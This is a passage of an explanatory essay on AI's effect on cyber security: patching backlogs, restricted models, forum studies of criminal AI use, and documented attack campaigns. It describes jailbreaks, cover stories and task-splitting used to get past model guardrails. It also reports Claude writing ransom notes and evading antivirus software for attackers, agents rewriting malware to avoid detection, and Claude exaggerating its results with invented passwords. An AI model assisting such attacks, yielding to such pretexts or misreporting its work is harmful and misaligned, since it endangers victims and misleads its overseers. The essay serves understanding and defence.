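Many defenders can't fix flaws faster than attackers use them. Old machines may have no supplier left to write a patch, so their flaws stay open for good. Industrial equipment often has the same problem, and an operator can't restart a water plant whenever a patch appears. IAPS noted that the first Glasswing members seemed to include none of the big makers of industrial controls, such as Siemens. Anthropic's June expansion partly addressed this by adding power and water organisations and hardware companies. For machines that nobody can patch, the usual advice is to make flaws harder to reach by separating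 networks and requiring a second proof of identity at login, and to keep logs that reveal intruders. These measures also take staff and money.

Overworked maintainers are a harder problem. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed time to write patches. Of 34 reports that curl published after the scan in May, its developers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to judge nine, according to VulnCheck. Since 26 October, the project has required reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to be made in public because there are so many of them.

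Anthropic has since offered maintainers more help, including a partnership with a foundation that helps them sort through reports. Other companies have formed coalitions for the same purpose, as Poireault describes in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026). But Anthropic's main response to its own backlog shifts work onto maintainers. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company said it had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 possible flaws, and offered to send projects its findings without human review. Projects have to sign up, and Anthropic says in *OSS Scanner* that the service is meant for those already keeping up with their serious reports. That advice is sensible, but it leaves out the projects that are struggling most.

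Careful checking seems to do more good than a larger number of reports. KIberblick, a German site about AI, runs a small search and checks every finding before reporting it. It reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The site is judging its own work, and 120 reports are far easier to handle than 5,000. Still, the gap between 80% and 12% is large enough to suggest that the bottleneck is partly due to the quality of reports. Paying for one round of repairs won't be enough either. After serious flaws came to light in PHP, a language that runs many websites, OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) argued that shared software needs steady investment beyond the initial fixes.

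Small firms can benefit from AI searches for flaws even without access to the best models. Most write little software, so they benefit when their suppliers search their code for flaws and fix them, as long as the firms install the updates. Firms that write their own software can use public models. The British teams found that many models near the frontier were about equally good at scanning code when given well-defined tasks, and that how a team used a model mattered more than which model it had. A clinic with no IT staff gets little from this, and its best protection is probably software that updates itself.

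### How long the head start lasted

Access to Mythos was restricted to give defenders time. Within weeks, the first rival, GPT-5.5, was available to anyone and came close to Mythos on AISI's attack tests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* took this as evidence that several companies' models were getting better at hacking at about the same time. Mythos kept a clearer lead in building exploits, so restricting it still kept some capability from the public.

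On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Mythos 5, the US government banned the export of the company's Mythos and Fable models, which shut out all non-American users. Muncaster pointed out that nobody knew what this would mean for the British government's own searches. Babuta's advice assumed that British companies would get such tools, which in June depended on the US government.

In August OpenAI also expanded Daybreak, its programme for defenders, into two tiers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. Daybreak Blue gave members GPT-5.6 Sol with some guardrails removed. Daybreak Red gave them GPT-5.6-Cyber, which they could use to test whether exploits worked. In OpenAI's tests, the Cyber model answered 95% of requests for advanced security work, compared with 2% for the Blue version and 1.5% for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol. Blue members could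 search for flaws, but they got little more help than the public with the harder work of proving them.

Days before, OpenAI had delayed its next model, Astra, after tests showed that it had reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that on 1 September OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly, but would at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Anthropic, by contrast, had held back a whole model in April. OpenAI's approach gives more people a useful tool, but it relies on guardrails that work.

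When the head start ended depends on how it is measured. It lasted a few weeks on AISI's attack tests, and about four months if it ended when another company had a model it considered too dangerous to release in full. Attackers who want a model with no guardrails must wait for an open-weight one, and AISI found that these trailed by four to seven months. If that gap held, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would have been due between August and November 2026.

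Mozilla and the British teams used this time well. Most open-source projects did not get enough help to do the same, and an industrial site that patches once a quarter had one or two chances to install fixes. On 27 August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter of a "limited window" to strengthen defences. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) put that window at months. Several of the signatories sell security products, but their estimate fits the dates above.

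### A weakness that takes years to remove

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement, the companies said the weaknesses were in the mathematics itself and had always existed (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name any algorithm and said they saw no immediate threat to the public.

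An ordinary patch corrects a mistake in one program. Cryptography relies on mathematical problems that nobody is supposed to be able to solve in a reasonable time. If one of them turns out to be easier than people thought, every program that relies on it is weak, however well written, and has to switch to a different method. Both ends of a connection have to support the new method, so a bank can't drop the old one until its customers' browsers and apps can switch too. Some devices have the old method built into their chips. If the weakness affects encryption, an eavesdropper who copied messages before the change could still read them afterwards.

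Governments and companies had already started moving to a replacement, the "post-quantum" methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. According to the statement, the American standards for these methods rest on different mathematics without the same weaknesses. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), had called this the ideal time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, because the world was choosing new methods anyway. He made an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all the hard problems cryptographers rely on.

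Anthropic had published an example just before his comment. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The attack affected no system in use. Under Babuta's argument, the best outcome is to find a weakness before anyone depends on the method, as happened here.

The December weaknesses are in methods that people already use. Anthropic and OpenAI knew about them first and have plenty of money and engineers, yet they don't expect to finish changing their own systems until the first half of 2027. They had previously planned to take several years. A hospital or a water company will probably need longer than either company, so its installation time, in the terms of the invented example, would be measured in years.

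Until everyone has switched, secrecy has to substitute for a patch. Both companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods, so attackers don't get the clue that a patch would give them. It is uncertain how long this can last, because everyone now knows there is something to find. The two companies made such discoveries independently within a few months, and they acknowledge in their statement that other countries have research labs too.

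The official warnings didn't make the risk easier to judge. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), three US agencies said on 2 December that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency, called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice. Both statements can be true if the danger is serious but not immediate. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets before the companies and the government coordinated their message. Because the companies have not named the algorithms, an organisation that can't replace everything at once still doesn't know which systems to change first.

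## How much have cyber criminals gained from AI?

Slow patching does less harm if criminals are also slow to use AI. Collier's talk at the showcase was based on a study by Hughes and colleagues, who first released it in March 2026 and have since extended it to 10 July. They found that criminals had gained most in spam, fraud and routine administration, and very little in breaking into computers. Evidence from autumn 2026 is less reassuring.

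### Crime as a small business

The researchers say that in the 1980s a few skilled enthusiasts built their own tools and tried them on company and government networks. Larger communities formed in the 1990s, and beginners, whom forum members call "skids", used other people's tools. Many of these tools were hard to set up, so people began selling help with them. Sellers eventually found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and charge for the results. Someone who wants to knock a rival's website offline can now pay a service to do it.

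In this economy, known as cybercrime-as-a-service, few people need to program. One group breaks into networks and sells the access, another rents out hijacked computers, and low-paid workers deal with the customers. Most of them rely on code, scam scripts and website templates that have circulated for years. Forum criminals rarely find new kinds of vulnerability because they lack the money and research skills of universities, security companies and governments. Before ChatGPT existed, Collier and Clayton (2022) made a related point in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, observing that people describe almost every cyber crime as sophisticated, even when it is quite ordinary.

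If this picture is right, AI that writes code removes an obstacle that most of these businesses had already overcome. Their harder problems are keeping servers running, turning stolen goods into money and growing without being shut down. Hughes and colleagues borrow a model of criminal start-ups from earlier work by Ross Anderson, Collier and others. In this model, a new technique needs the right conditions and people with the skill to try it, and then a way to grow. It may run into bottlenecks or determined defenders. If it survives, competitors join in until there are too few victims for all of them. Criminals have no investors to carry them through early failures, so most experiments soon end.

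The researchers used two invented scenarios to mark the limits of what AI might do to this economy. They called the upper limit the "Stand-Alone Complex", after the Japanese science fiction series *Ghost in the Shell*. In it, one person can buy a "cybercrime-gang-in-a-box", a package of AI agents that runs a whole criminal operation unattended. The agents would find victims, write to them, maintain the servers and collect the money. The researchers expect some human work to remain even then, because improvised tools break and police and technology companies respond. They also expect owners of these packages to fight each other over hijacked machines and customers.

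In the lower scenario, "vibercrime", the cybercrime business stays much as it was. Skilled criminals use coding assistants to work somewhat faster and manage more projects at once, while beginners produce shoddy tools that they don't understand.

### How the researchers read the forums

The posts came from CrimeBB, an archive at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre that holds more than 100 million posts from over 15 years. It covers forums that anyone can join, including some on the dark web, which people can reach only through anonymity networks such as Tor. The researchers searched for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" and collected all 808,526 matching threads up to 10 December 2025. Of these, 97,895 had started since November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

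The search returned 97,895 threads, but far fewer were about AI, because the search words included "model" and "prompt", which also turn up in conversations about phones and command lines. A topic model, a program that groups texts on similar subjects, sorted the threads into 122 topics, and the researchers judged only 11 of these to be about AI. They never counted more than 100 threads a month in those topics. But the program also missed many threads about AI. On six boards that one forum had set aside for AI, it failed to place 43.7% of the threads in any topic.

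Two of the researchers then read about 3,200 threads closely. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates and another 300 from across the topics. An AI classifier, built on a small open-weight OpenAI model, picked out the other 2,603 as being about vibe coding or hacking. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

About 80% of the threads the classifier picked were relevant. It was also supposed to label each thread, for instance as one in which somebody had overcome a barrier or changed their way of working, but the labels were wrong on almost every post and the researchers discarded them. They also found that the classifier's picks gave a "wholly misleading" picture when read alone, because they consisted mostly of long discussions about vibe coding. The random samples turned up other, far more common uses of AI that the classifier hadn't been set up to find.

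More than four fifths of the closely read threads came from this classifier, so the sample is a poor guide to how common anything was. But this bias strengthens the study's main finding, because the sample over-represented people who were trying to code with AI, and the researchers still found hardly any beginners whom it had turned into capable criminals. A more serious problem is that they estimated how many threads the classifier had wrongly selected, but not how many relevant ones it had missed among the 95,292 it set aside.

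### Dark AI

Until late 2024, sellers advertised new dark AI products on most of the major forums. Members asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking and posted excitedly about a chatbot that would discuss illegal subjects, usually in very general terms. Those who tried to get working code from the products complained that the output needed an expert to fix it. The researchers found no significant evidence that anyone had successfully used the products to learn hacking or build a tool. The apparent makers of one famous product withdrew it and told the forum that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

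A second study, *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026), reached the same view after examining 163 threads from 21 forums between January and July 2025. The forums included elite ones that admit members only by invitation or after vetting, which CrimeBB's open forums can't represent. The study counted 27 dark AI products, 21 of which came up only once or twice. Experienced members dismissed many as scams or as jailbroken versions of ordinary chatbots. Some buyers feared that sellers had built in back doors to take whatever the buyers stole.

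Some of the products worked, at least a little. Hughes and colleagues cite a study by Lin and others, who got access to such services in 2023 and used them to produce basic malicious code and phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. The 212 services in the study ran on only eight underlying systems, so they varied much less than the advertising implied.

Hughes and colleagues think dark AI mattered to the forums mainly as a shared pastime. Beginners had long bought trivial hacking kit and installed specialist software because it made them feel like hackers, and talking to a rude chatbot served the same purpose. That would explain why dark AI products were discussed so much but had so few satisfied customers. Press coverage and security companies' marketing kept the excitement going.

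### Coding assistants helped people who could already code

Ordinary chatbots were more useful. One forum member had spent an hour trying ten different scripts to download emails and list their subject lines, and was about to give up when ChatGPT wrote one that worked first time. That task wasn't criminal, and neither were most of the success stories, which came from members' day jobs and hobby projects. In criminal projects, AI mainly helped with the generic parts of the software, where it replaced searching the web for an error message or copying from a cheat sheet.

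The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using AI to find a new vulnerability or meaningfully improve malware. One member posted instructions for using a chatbot to hide malicious code from antivirus software. Another replied that a security analyst facing this kind of opponent would celebrate and could go home after an hour.

Vibe coding did little for beginners because they didn't know what to ask for and couldn't tell which part of the result was broken. A ready-made script was easier to get and more likely to work. Many beginners had also joined the forums for company and wanted to learn from people rather than a machine. The University of Strathclyde, where Thomas works, called the change "an evolution rather than a revolution".

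The threads that Dupont and colleagues collected contain similar complaints. One forum member argued that AI had made it slightly easier to write scripts and phishing emails, but that good malware still took advanced knowledge. They then wondered whether they were only saying this to protect their own job. Others were more impressed, and one called AI a weapon that saved them a lot of time. The researchers rated almost a third of the threads as highly expert, but concluded that criminal use of AI was still experimental in the first half of 2025.

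### Guardrails slowed criminals down

Forum members had some success at jailbreaking the mainstream models early on. After late 2024 they became frustrated, because working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week before the companies blocked them. Some people moved to open-weight models on their own computers, where a jailbreak keeps working because the model never changes. They found these models slower, less capable and demanding to run. Members of the elite forums also told each other that a home computer could not match the commercial services.

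Hughes and colleagues found "compelling evidence" that guardrails made large-scale criminal use of AI harder, though they are critical of the AI industry and remark that it may seem odd for them to praise its safety measures. A patient person can look for a new jailbreak every week, but a business that sends thousands of requests a day needs a method that works reliably, and constant repairs reduce its profit.

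They also point to a paid service that turned photographs of women into fake nude images. Nobody would pay for this if everyone could do it with an ordinary chatbot, so they suggest tracking the prices of such services to measure how well guardrails work. The idea is clever, but the example is not very comforting, because the sellers charged about a dollar a picture in 2023. Guardrails had evidently not made the images expensive to produce.

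How long this friction lasts depends on the models that people can download. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models was making the debate about restricting Mythos irrelevant. The forum members who rejected such models in 2025 did so because they were worse, and the models have improved since. By July, according to the security company ThreatDown (2026), there was a thriving market in jailbroken access to leading models, and thousands of open models without guardrails were available. ThreatDown had products to sell, and the number of available models doesn't show how much criminals gained from them.

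### Spam and fraud gained most

AI was most useful in schemes that already depended on volume. Spammers had long filled websites with cheap text, pushed them up Google's rankings and collected the advertising money. Language models made the text almost free. At the same time, each page earned less, because Google began to show AI summaries above its search results and some people stopped using search altogether. Spammers responded by making more pages. Others generated e-books to sell and earned perhaps a few hundred dollars a week, after a lot of copying, pasting and editing.

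Operators of social media bots used AI to vary what their fake accounts wrote, which makes the bots harder to detect because platforms catch them partly by looking for repeated patterns. The University of Edinburgh listed this among the most successful uses of AI in the study, together with bots that harass women or make money from fraud. Hughes and colleagues consider harassment a more urgent problem than AI's effect on traditional cyber crime.

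In romance scams, criminals used cloned voices and generated pictures to seem more convincing, and chatbots to talk to more victims at once. But some scammers believed AI had also hurt their business, because lonely people were now talking to chatbots instead of to them, and the rest had grown suspicious. One member advised another, who worked with a real woman, to advertise that she was real and charge more.

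Dupont and colleagues found more ambitious fraud tools on offer, including an automated caller that would ring a bank's customers, talk to them like a person and get their one-time passcodes. In an interview for Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, Dupont expected fraudsters to profit from AI sooner than malware writers. Individuals have little of the defensive AI that increasingly protects organisations.

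### "Don't panic", and what people leave unsaid

The researchers advise against panic mainly because technical skill plays a small part in this kind of crime. AI may save software companies a lot of time, but a gang that mostly reuses old code has less time to save. Guardrails and overcrowded markets hold such gangs back further. But the researchers expect new criminal markets to follow if ordinary companies learn to automate whole jobs with AI agents.

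The forum posts used in the May talk ended four months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so they can't show any effect of the announcement. Mythos also matters for the theory, which is reassuring partly because forum criminals lack the skill to discover new vulnerabilities. A model like Mythos could supply much of that skill, though criminals would still have the problem of turning a break-in into money.

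What criminals choose to post may not show everything they do. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that a person with a profitable method has good reason to keep quiet. But they argue that somebody would have sold such a method, because the forums exist largely to trade in things that work, AI was fashionable, and anyone who could demonstrate a repeatable method would have won customers and admiration. Up to the end of 2025, they found no market in AI services for running hijacked computers, setting up servers or moving stolen money.

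This is a good argument against large, widespread gains, because thousands of forum members could hardly all keep the same secret, but it is much weaker against gains by a few criminals. Someone whose AI tool reliably breaks into companies may earn more by using it than by selling it, and may never visit an open forum. Some of the trade has probably also moved to services such as Telegram and Discord. The researchers reply that a real advance there would have spread back to the forums, which seems likely but might take some time.

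In the researchers' own data, discussion of using AI to write articles peaked early and then declined steadily. They read this as a sign of success, with members sharing methods at first and then using them without posting about it. Discussion of dark AI also declined, which they attributed to disappointment. Both readings are plausible because members described results in the first case and complained in the second, but the number of posts alone would not have distinguished the two.

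*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly by looking at fraud. It analysed about 373,000 posts and comments, up to January 2026, from nine communities on Dread, a large dark-web forum. It ordered the communities by their role in a fraud, from hacking tools and stolen card data to banks and money laundering. Only 0.30% of the content mentioned any of 32 AI-related terms, and 62% of those mentions came from the hacking community. The community about banks had three mentions in eight years, and the one about laundering had five.

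The researchers describe AI as saturating the parts of the forum where members share knowledge. That is a strong word for a subject that came up in about 1% of the hacking community's posts. Mentions across the forum did increase roughly twentyfold after ChatGPT's release, however, and the researchers will have missed some discussion because their search terms left out "AI" on its own.

Yet the same paper cites FBI figures for 2025 of more than 22,000 complaints about fraud involving AI, with losses above $893 million. Reported losses from all cyber-enabled crime were $16.6 billion in 2024. The FBI's figure for AI fraud is rough, because victims can't always tell whether AI was involved. But even a much smaller figure would suggest that fraudsters use AI without discussing it. The people who talk about AI on Dread may not be the ones using it for fraud.

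Records of how people used AI also differ from the forum posts. In the year to March 2026, Anthropic collected data on 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them, or about 560, had used its models for offensive tooling such as malware. Hughes and colleagues had found malware to be a marginal use. Both results can be right, because Anthropic counted only accounts it had caught misusing its models for cyber attacks. Someone who asked for help with a shop page for stolen cards would probably not be among them. The percentage also doesn't show whether the malware was any good. Still, hundreds of people were attempting something that forum members hardly ever reported doing successfully.

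Investigations of real break-ins also support the advice not to panic. The security company Sophos, posting as sophosxops, said it saw "no AI-driven sea change" in the more than 600 cases in its 2026 report on intruders, and that attackers mostly stuck with what already worked. Investigators can't always tell how an intruder wrote a tool, so they will have missed some use of AI, but they would have been much less likely to miss a big jump in what ordinary intruders could do.

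### The first half of 2026

For the extended version, Hughes and colleagues collected posts up to 10 July 2026, which brought the total since November 2022 to 175,290 threads. They closely read 575 of the threads from the new period.

The biggest change began in January, when many members started using Claude for vibe coding, at about the same time as the software industry did. They used it for the ordinary programming that an illegal business needs, and seldom for anything specific to hacking. Beginners complained that they still couldn't get useful results. People who had built something with AI complained that their projects were becoming difficult to maintain, and many who announced a finished project found that nobody would pay for it. Prices for programming work fell, and some members were supplementing their income from fraud with low-paid manual jobs.

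The classifier had selected 548 of the 575 threads, and the researchers warn that its picks overrepresent vibe coding, so the threads are weak evidence of how far the practice had spread. Two other measures also suggest that it was spreading. Threads that mentioned Claude increased rapidly across the whole collection in early 2026, and NordLayer's *The release of Claude Opus 4.6 correlates with a record rise* (2026) reported a 44% jump in dark-web discussion of AI after that model's release in February. NordLayer sells security software, but a count of posts is harder to exaggerate than a judgment of how dangerous they are.

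Jailbreaking methods had become more elaborate, which the researchers took as a sign that the companies' countermeasures were working fairly well. Criminals used AI agents mostly for dull maintenance work and for running bots. Some connected their bots to racks of real mobile phones to get past platforms' device checks. Scammers also sold other criminals fake access to Claude, which suggests there was demand for real access.

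Although this sample runs three months past the announcement of Mythos, it provides little evidence of what criminals could do with a model that strong, because Anthropic had restricted access to the preview version. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that forum members, who had only the public announcement to go on, were divided. Some didn't believe Anthropic's claims, while many others speculated about what such a model could do.

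Hughes and colleagues also warn that if AI puts many programmers out of work, some may turn to crime, bringing skills that forum beginners lack. They suggest this could become AI's most important effect on cyber crime. Anxiety about jobs had been growing on the forums since the middle of 2025. The researchers found worried posts about shrinking incomes, but they have no evidence yet that job losses from AI have driven programmers to crime.

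### The market starts to appear

The argument was that a market would have appeared, and by the spring of 2026 something like one was forming. Sophos found brokers selling access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. It also found that offers to hire or work with people who could use AI for crime had been growing in number since January. In March and April, sellers advertised a platform for sorting stolen company data with machine learning, a chatbot for writing malware, and a version of a well-known intrusion tool that could be connected to Claude. In the earlier period, Hughes and colleagues had found no serious malware or tool for sale with a built-in language model.

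Sophos had not tested any of these products, but thought that "AI" was often a marketing label and that the intrusion tool offered convenience more than new methods. Dupont also said in the Help Net Security interview that "advertising does not mean adoption", though he proposed measuring the share of criminal products that claim to use AI as a sign of when the experimental phase is ending.

Security companies disagreed about how much criminals had gained from AI by the summer. In June, Muncaster (2026) reported in *Infosecurity Europe* that Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon had warned of a surge in AI crime tools on the dark web. The same month, Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) described AI as speeding up routine criminal work, and noted that attackers were not taking up fully autonomous hacking as expected. ReliaQuest found a broad trade in discounted accounts,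 jailbreaks and specialist help with deepfakes and automated call centres. All of these companies gain from customers' fear of AI, so Rapid7's more modest account is the most persuasive. It also agrees best with what the academics found.

Skilled criminals were getting more out of AI than that account might suggest. In a separate report, Sophos (2026) described an operator linked to ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. The operator used AI agents to quickly try out ways of evading security software, work that would have taken a human developer weeks. Beginners couldn't have done the same, which fits the finding that AI helps those who already know what they are doing.

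Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* that by October the security company Bitsight had found an autonomous hacking tool for sale on criminal forums. The tool ran on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use an AI model and charge the cost to an account, so the victims of the theft were paying for the attacks. Bitsight also recorded a 67% increase in criminals' discussion of AI agents. In November, Mousicos (2026) reported in *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* that another security company, Check Point, had found criminals using AI agents to carry out attack campaigns autonomously.

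Most of the trade still looked more like vibercrime. At the end of October, Sandle (2026) wrote in *AI-as-a-service* that criminals were mainly sharing prompts, tools and access in order to expand existing kinds of fraud. But Hughes and colleagues had treated the lack of a market in AI attack tools as evidence that the tools weren't much use. By that reasoning, the market that appeared in the autumn is evidence that the tools have become more useful, though nobody has yet published a count of the break-ins they caused.

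## Have state hackers and organised gangs gained more?

Intelligence services and ransomware groups rarely need to ask strangers on an open forum for help, so the forum study could not measure what they gain from AI. Most of its reassuring arguments don't apply to these groups either. Forum criminals mostly reuse old code, but spies breaking into a defence ministry often need new tools and flaws that nobody has fixed. Guardrails reduce criminals' profits, but a government can pay for new accounts every week or run an open-weight model on its own computers. The lack of a market in AI attack tools up to 2025 is also not evidence about groups that keep their tools to themselves.

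One argument partly carries over, which is that AI that supplies skill is worth less to people who already have it. But a skilled team may be short of labour, because a few experts can deal with only a few victims at a time. Most of the cases companies documented in 2025 and 2026 show AI relieving that shortage.

### Extortion and espionage in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude looked for poorly protected networks, collected passwords, disguised malicious programs and sorted the stolen records. It also read the victims' financial data to work out how much they could pay, and wrote ransom notes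 demanding between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. The criminal gave it a file of preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. When some early attempts to evade antivirus software failed, Claude came up with others. Anthropic doesn't say whether any victim paid.

It is hard to tell how much the criminal did personally. Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said at the time that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Three months later, when reporting a more autonomous case, Anthropic wrote that humans in the earlier one had "remained very much in the loop".

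That newer case was a spying campaign. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also hid the overall plan from Claude by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate.

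Claude mapped networks, found flaws, tried exploits and searched stolen data for valuable material. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack, using stolen passwords and deciding what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The group relied mostly on free, standard hacking tools. Claude also exaggerated its results. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so someone had to check everything it claimed.

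Critics doubted the report within days. Dan Tentler, who runs the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get far more out of these models than everyone else could. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people to get open models regulated out of existence. Such doubts were hard to settle because the report names no victims and gives no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other companies could look for in their own records.

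Its best-known figure, that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, is also weak. Anthropic inferred it from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, which gives thousands of routine scans more weight than the single decision to attack. The percentage therefore shouldn't be read as how much AI contributed to the attack. Anthropic's account of what Claude did is still believable, because a company that only wanted to frighten people would probably have left out the small number of break-ins and the invented passwords.

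North Korea used AI to make up for missing skills in a scheme that required no hacking. According to the Anthropic report from August, its operatives used Claude to win and keep remote jobs at foreign technology companies, and their salaries were meant to pay for weapons programmes. Many seemed unable to do basic technical work or write a professional message without Claude. Building the visible parts of websites made up 61% of their activity.

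### Spies, data thieves and a lone activist in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian espionage campaign that Anthropic linked to Midnight Blizzard, a long-established state hacking group. The operators used AI to build and run fake login pages, break into email accounts and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. If a security product recognised one of their malicious programs, AI agents rewrote it until it went undetected. Defenders normally slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, but this automation let the attackers replace a tool with little effort. The human operator mostly adjusted the agents' instructions.

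The campaign took email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Anthropic counted more than 20 targets, but that includes organisations the group had only scouted or planned to attack.

The same report describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to leak it. One of them broke into a software provider and used its systems to take data from about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which let anyone holding them into an account without a password, from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of this work. Some affiliates used their victims' AI accounts to run their attacks.

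A single French-speaking activist targeted 42 European political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and broke into at least 14. The activist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, software that runs many websites, against at least four of the targets. Anthropic says that Claude helped develop the exploit, but does not say whether Claude or the activist found the flaw.

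Another group, whose members spoke Chinese, used AI agents to search security products for flaws around the clock. One of its projects produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group targeted about 50 organisations, and its confirmed victims included an education company and a retailer.

Attackers who used AI did not always succeed. A Russian-speaking extortionist attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every route to it failed. Anthropic also found that people still chose the targets and decided how to make money from the results. Greater AI autonomy did not always mean greater harm, since a person had directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins.

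Anthropic concluded that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The activist is a good example, but the other cases are less convincing, because Midnight Blizzard was already among the most capable groups in the world and one member of the Chinese-speaking group had been an intern at a security company. In a separate study of 832 banned accounts, Anthropic argued that orchestration, meaning the ability to make AI tools work together on an attack, now distinguishes dangerous users better than technical skill does. Setting up such a system also takes some skill, but free packages now automate much of this, and several of the groups used them.

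None of the cyber cases involved Mythos. Claude's more widely available models were enough, so restricting Mythos could not have prevented these attacks.

### Has AI found a zero-day in a real attack?

Most of these attacks used stolen passwords and other familiar methods. An attack using a zero-day that AI found would be better evidence that AI gives attackers new abilities as well as saving them time. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* still described AI's benefits to attackers as productivity gains in reconnaissance, deception and writing malware.

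On 11 May, the month of the showcase, Google announced what it believed was the first case. Well-known criminal groups had been planning a mass attack with a script that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular system administration tool, though they would still have needed valid passwords. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) inferred the use of AI from the script's textbook-style explanations and invented severity score. These are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, although Google had high confidence in both. Google also argued that the flaw lay in a mistaken assumption by the programmer, which language models are better at spotting than older tools for finding flaws.

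No victims are known. Google told the software's maker, which released a patch. The criminals' own mistakes had probably hindered them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). Google did not think the criminals had used its Gemini models and thought Mythos was unlikely too, according to Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit*.

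A case that Amazon published on 20 November is much stronger, because Amazon could read the attacker's records. On 10 September its analysts had found an unprotected server running Cairn, a free system that coordinates several AI agents to test a network's defences. Anyone on the internet could see the operator's instructions and the agents' output. The operator had given the agents a list of addresses belonging to East Asian universities and told them to gain access. Amazon said the agents then planned and adjusted the attack "without the operator choosing each next step" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Amazon*, 2026).

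On one university's server, the agents found MONAI Label, a program for labelling medical images. They took about 11 minutes to go from examining how it worked to being able to place files on the server, and they later gained full control of the machine. The operator then directed them into a second university's network. Amazon inferred that the agents had used the same flaw in MONAI Label to get into a server there, according to Bureau of AI's *China-linked actor's AI agents on Cairn exploited a MONAI Label zero-day*.

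The agents failed repeatedly elsewhere during the 48-hour campaign. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) reports that one attempt took 16 hours and 148 actions and still failed. In another, the agents spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords. A human expert would have given up on both much earlier. The operator lost little by letting the agents persist, so one success was enough to make the campaign worthwhile.

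Amazon had high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day because it found no earlier fix, warning or database entry for it (Prokerala, *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day*, 2026). It had only moderate confidence that the attacker was linked to China, based partly on the language of the instructions and the time zone. MONAI Label's developers confirmed the flaw and rated it critical. By 24 November, the US cyber security agency had added it to its list of flaws to fix, according to Constantin's *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (2026). The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) noted that no patched version existed yet.

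This is good evidence that AI agents have found and used a new flaw during a real attack, but not that they can do so against well-defended software. MONAI Label is a specialised research tool, and its makers have not spent years hardening it the way browser makers have hardened browsers.

### Patches and government networks

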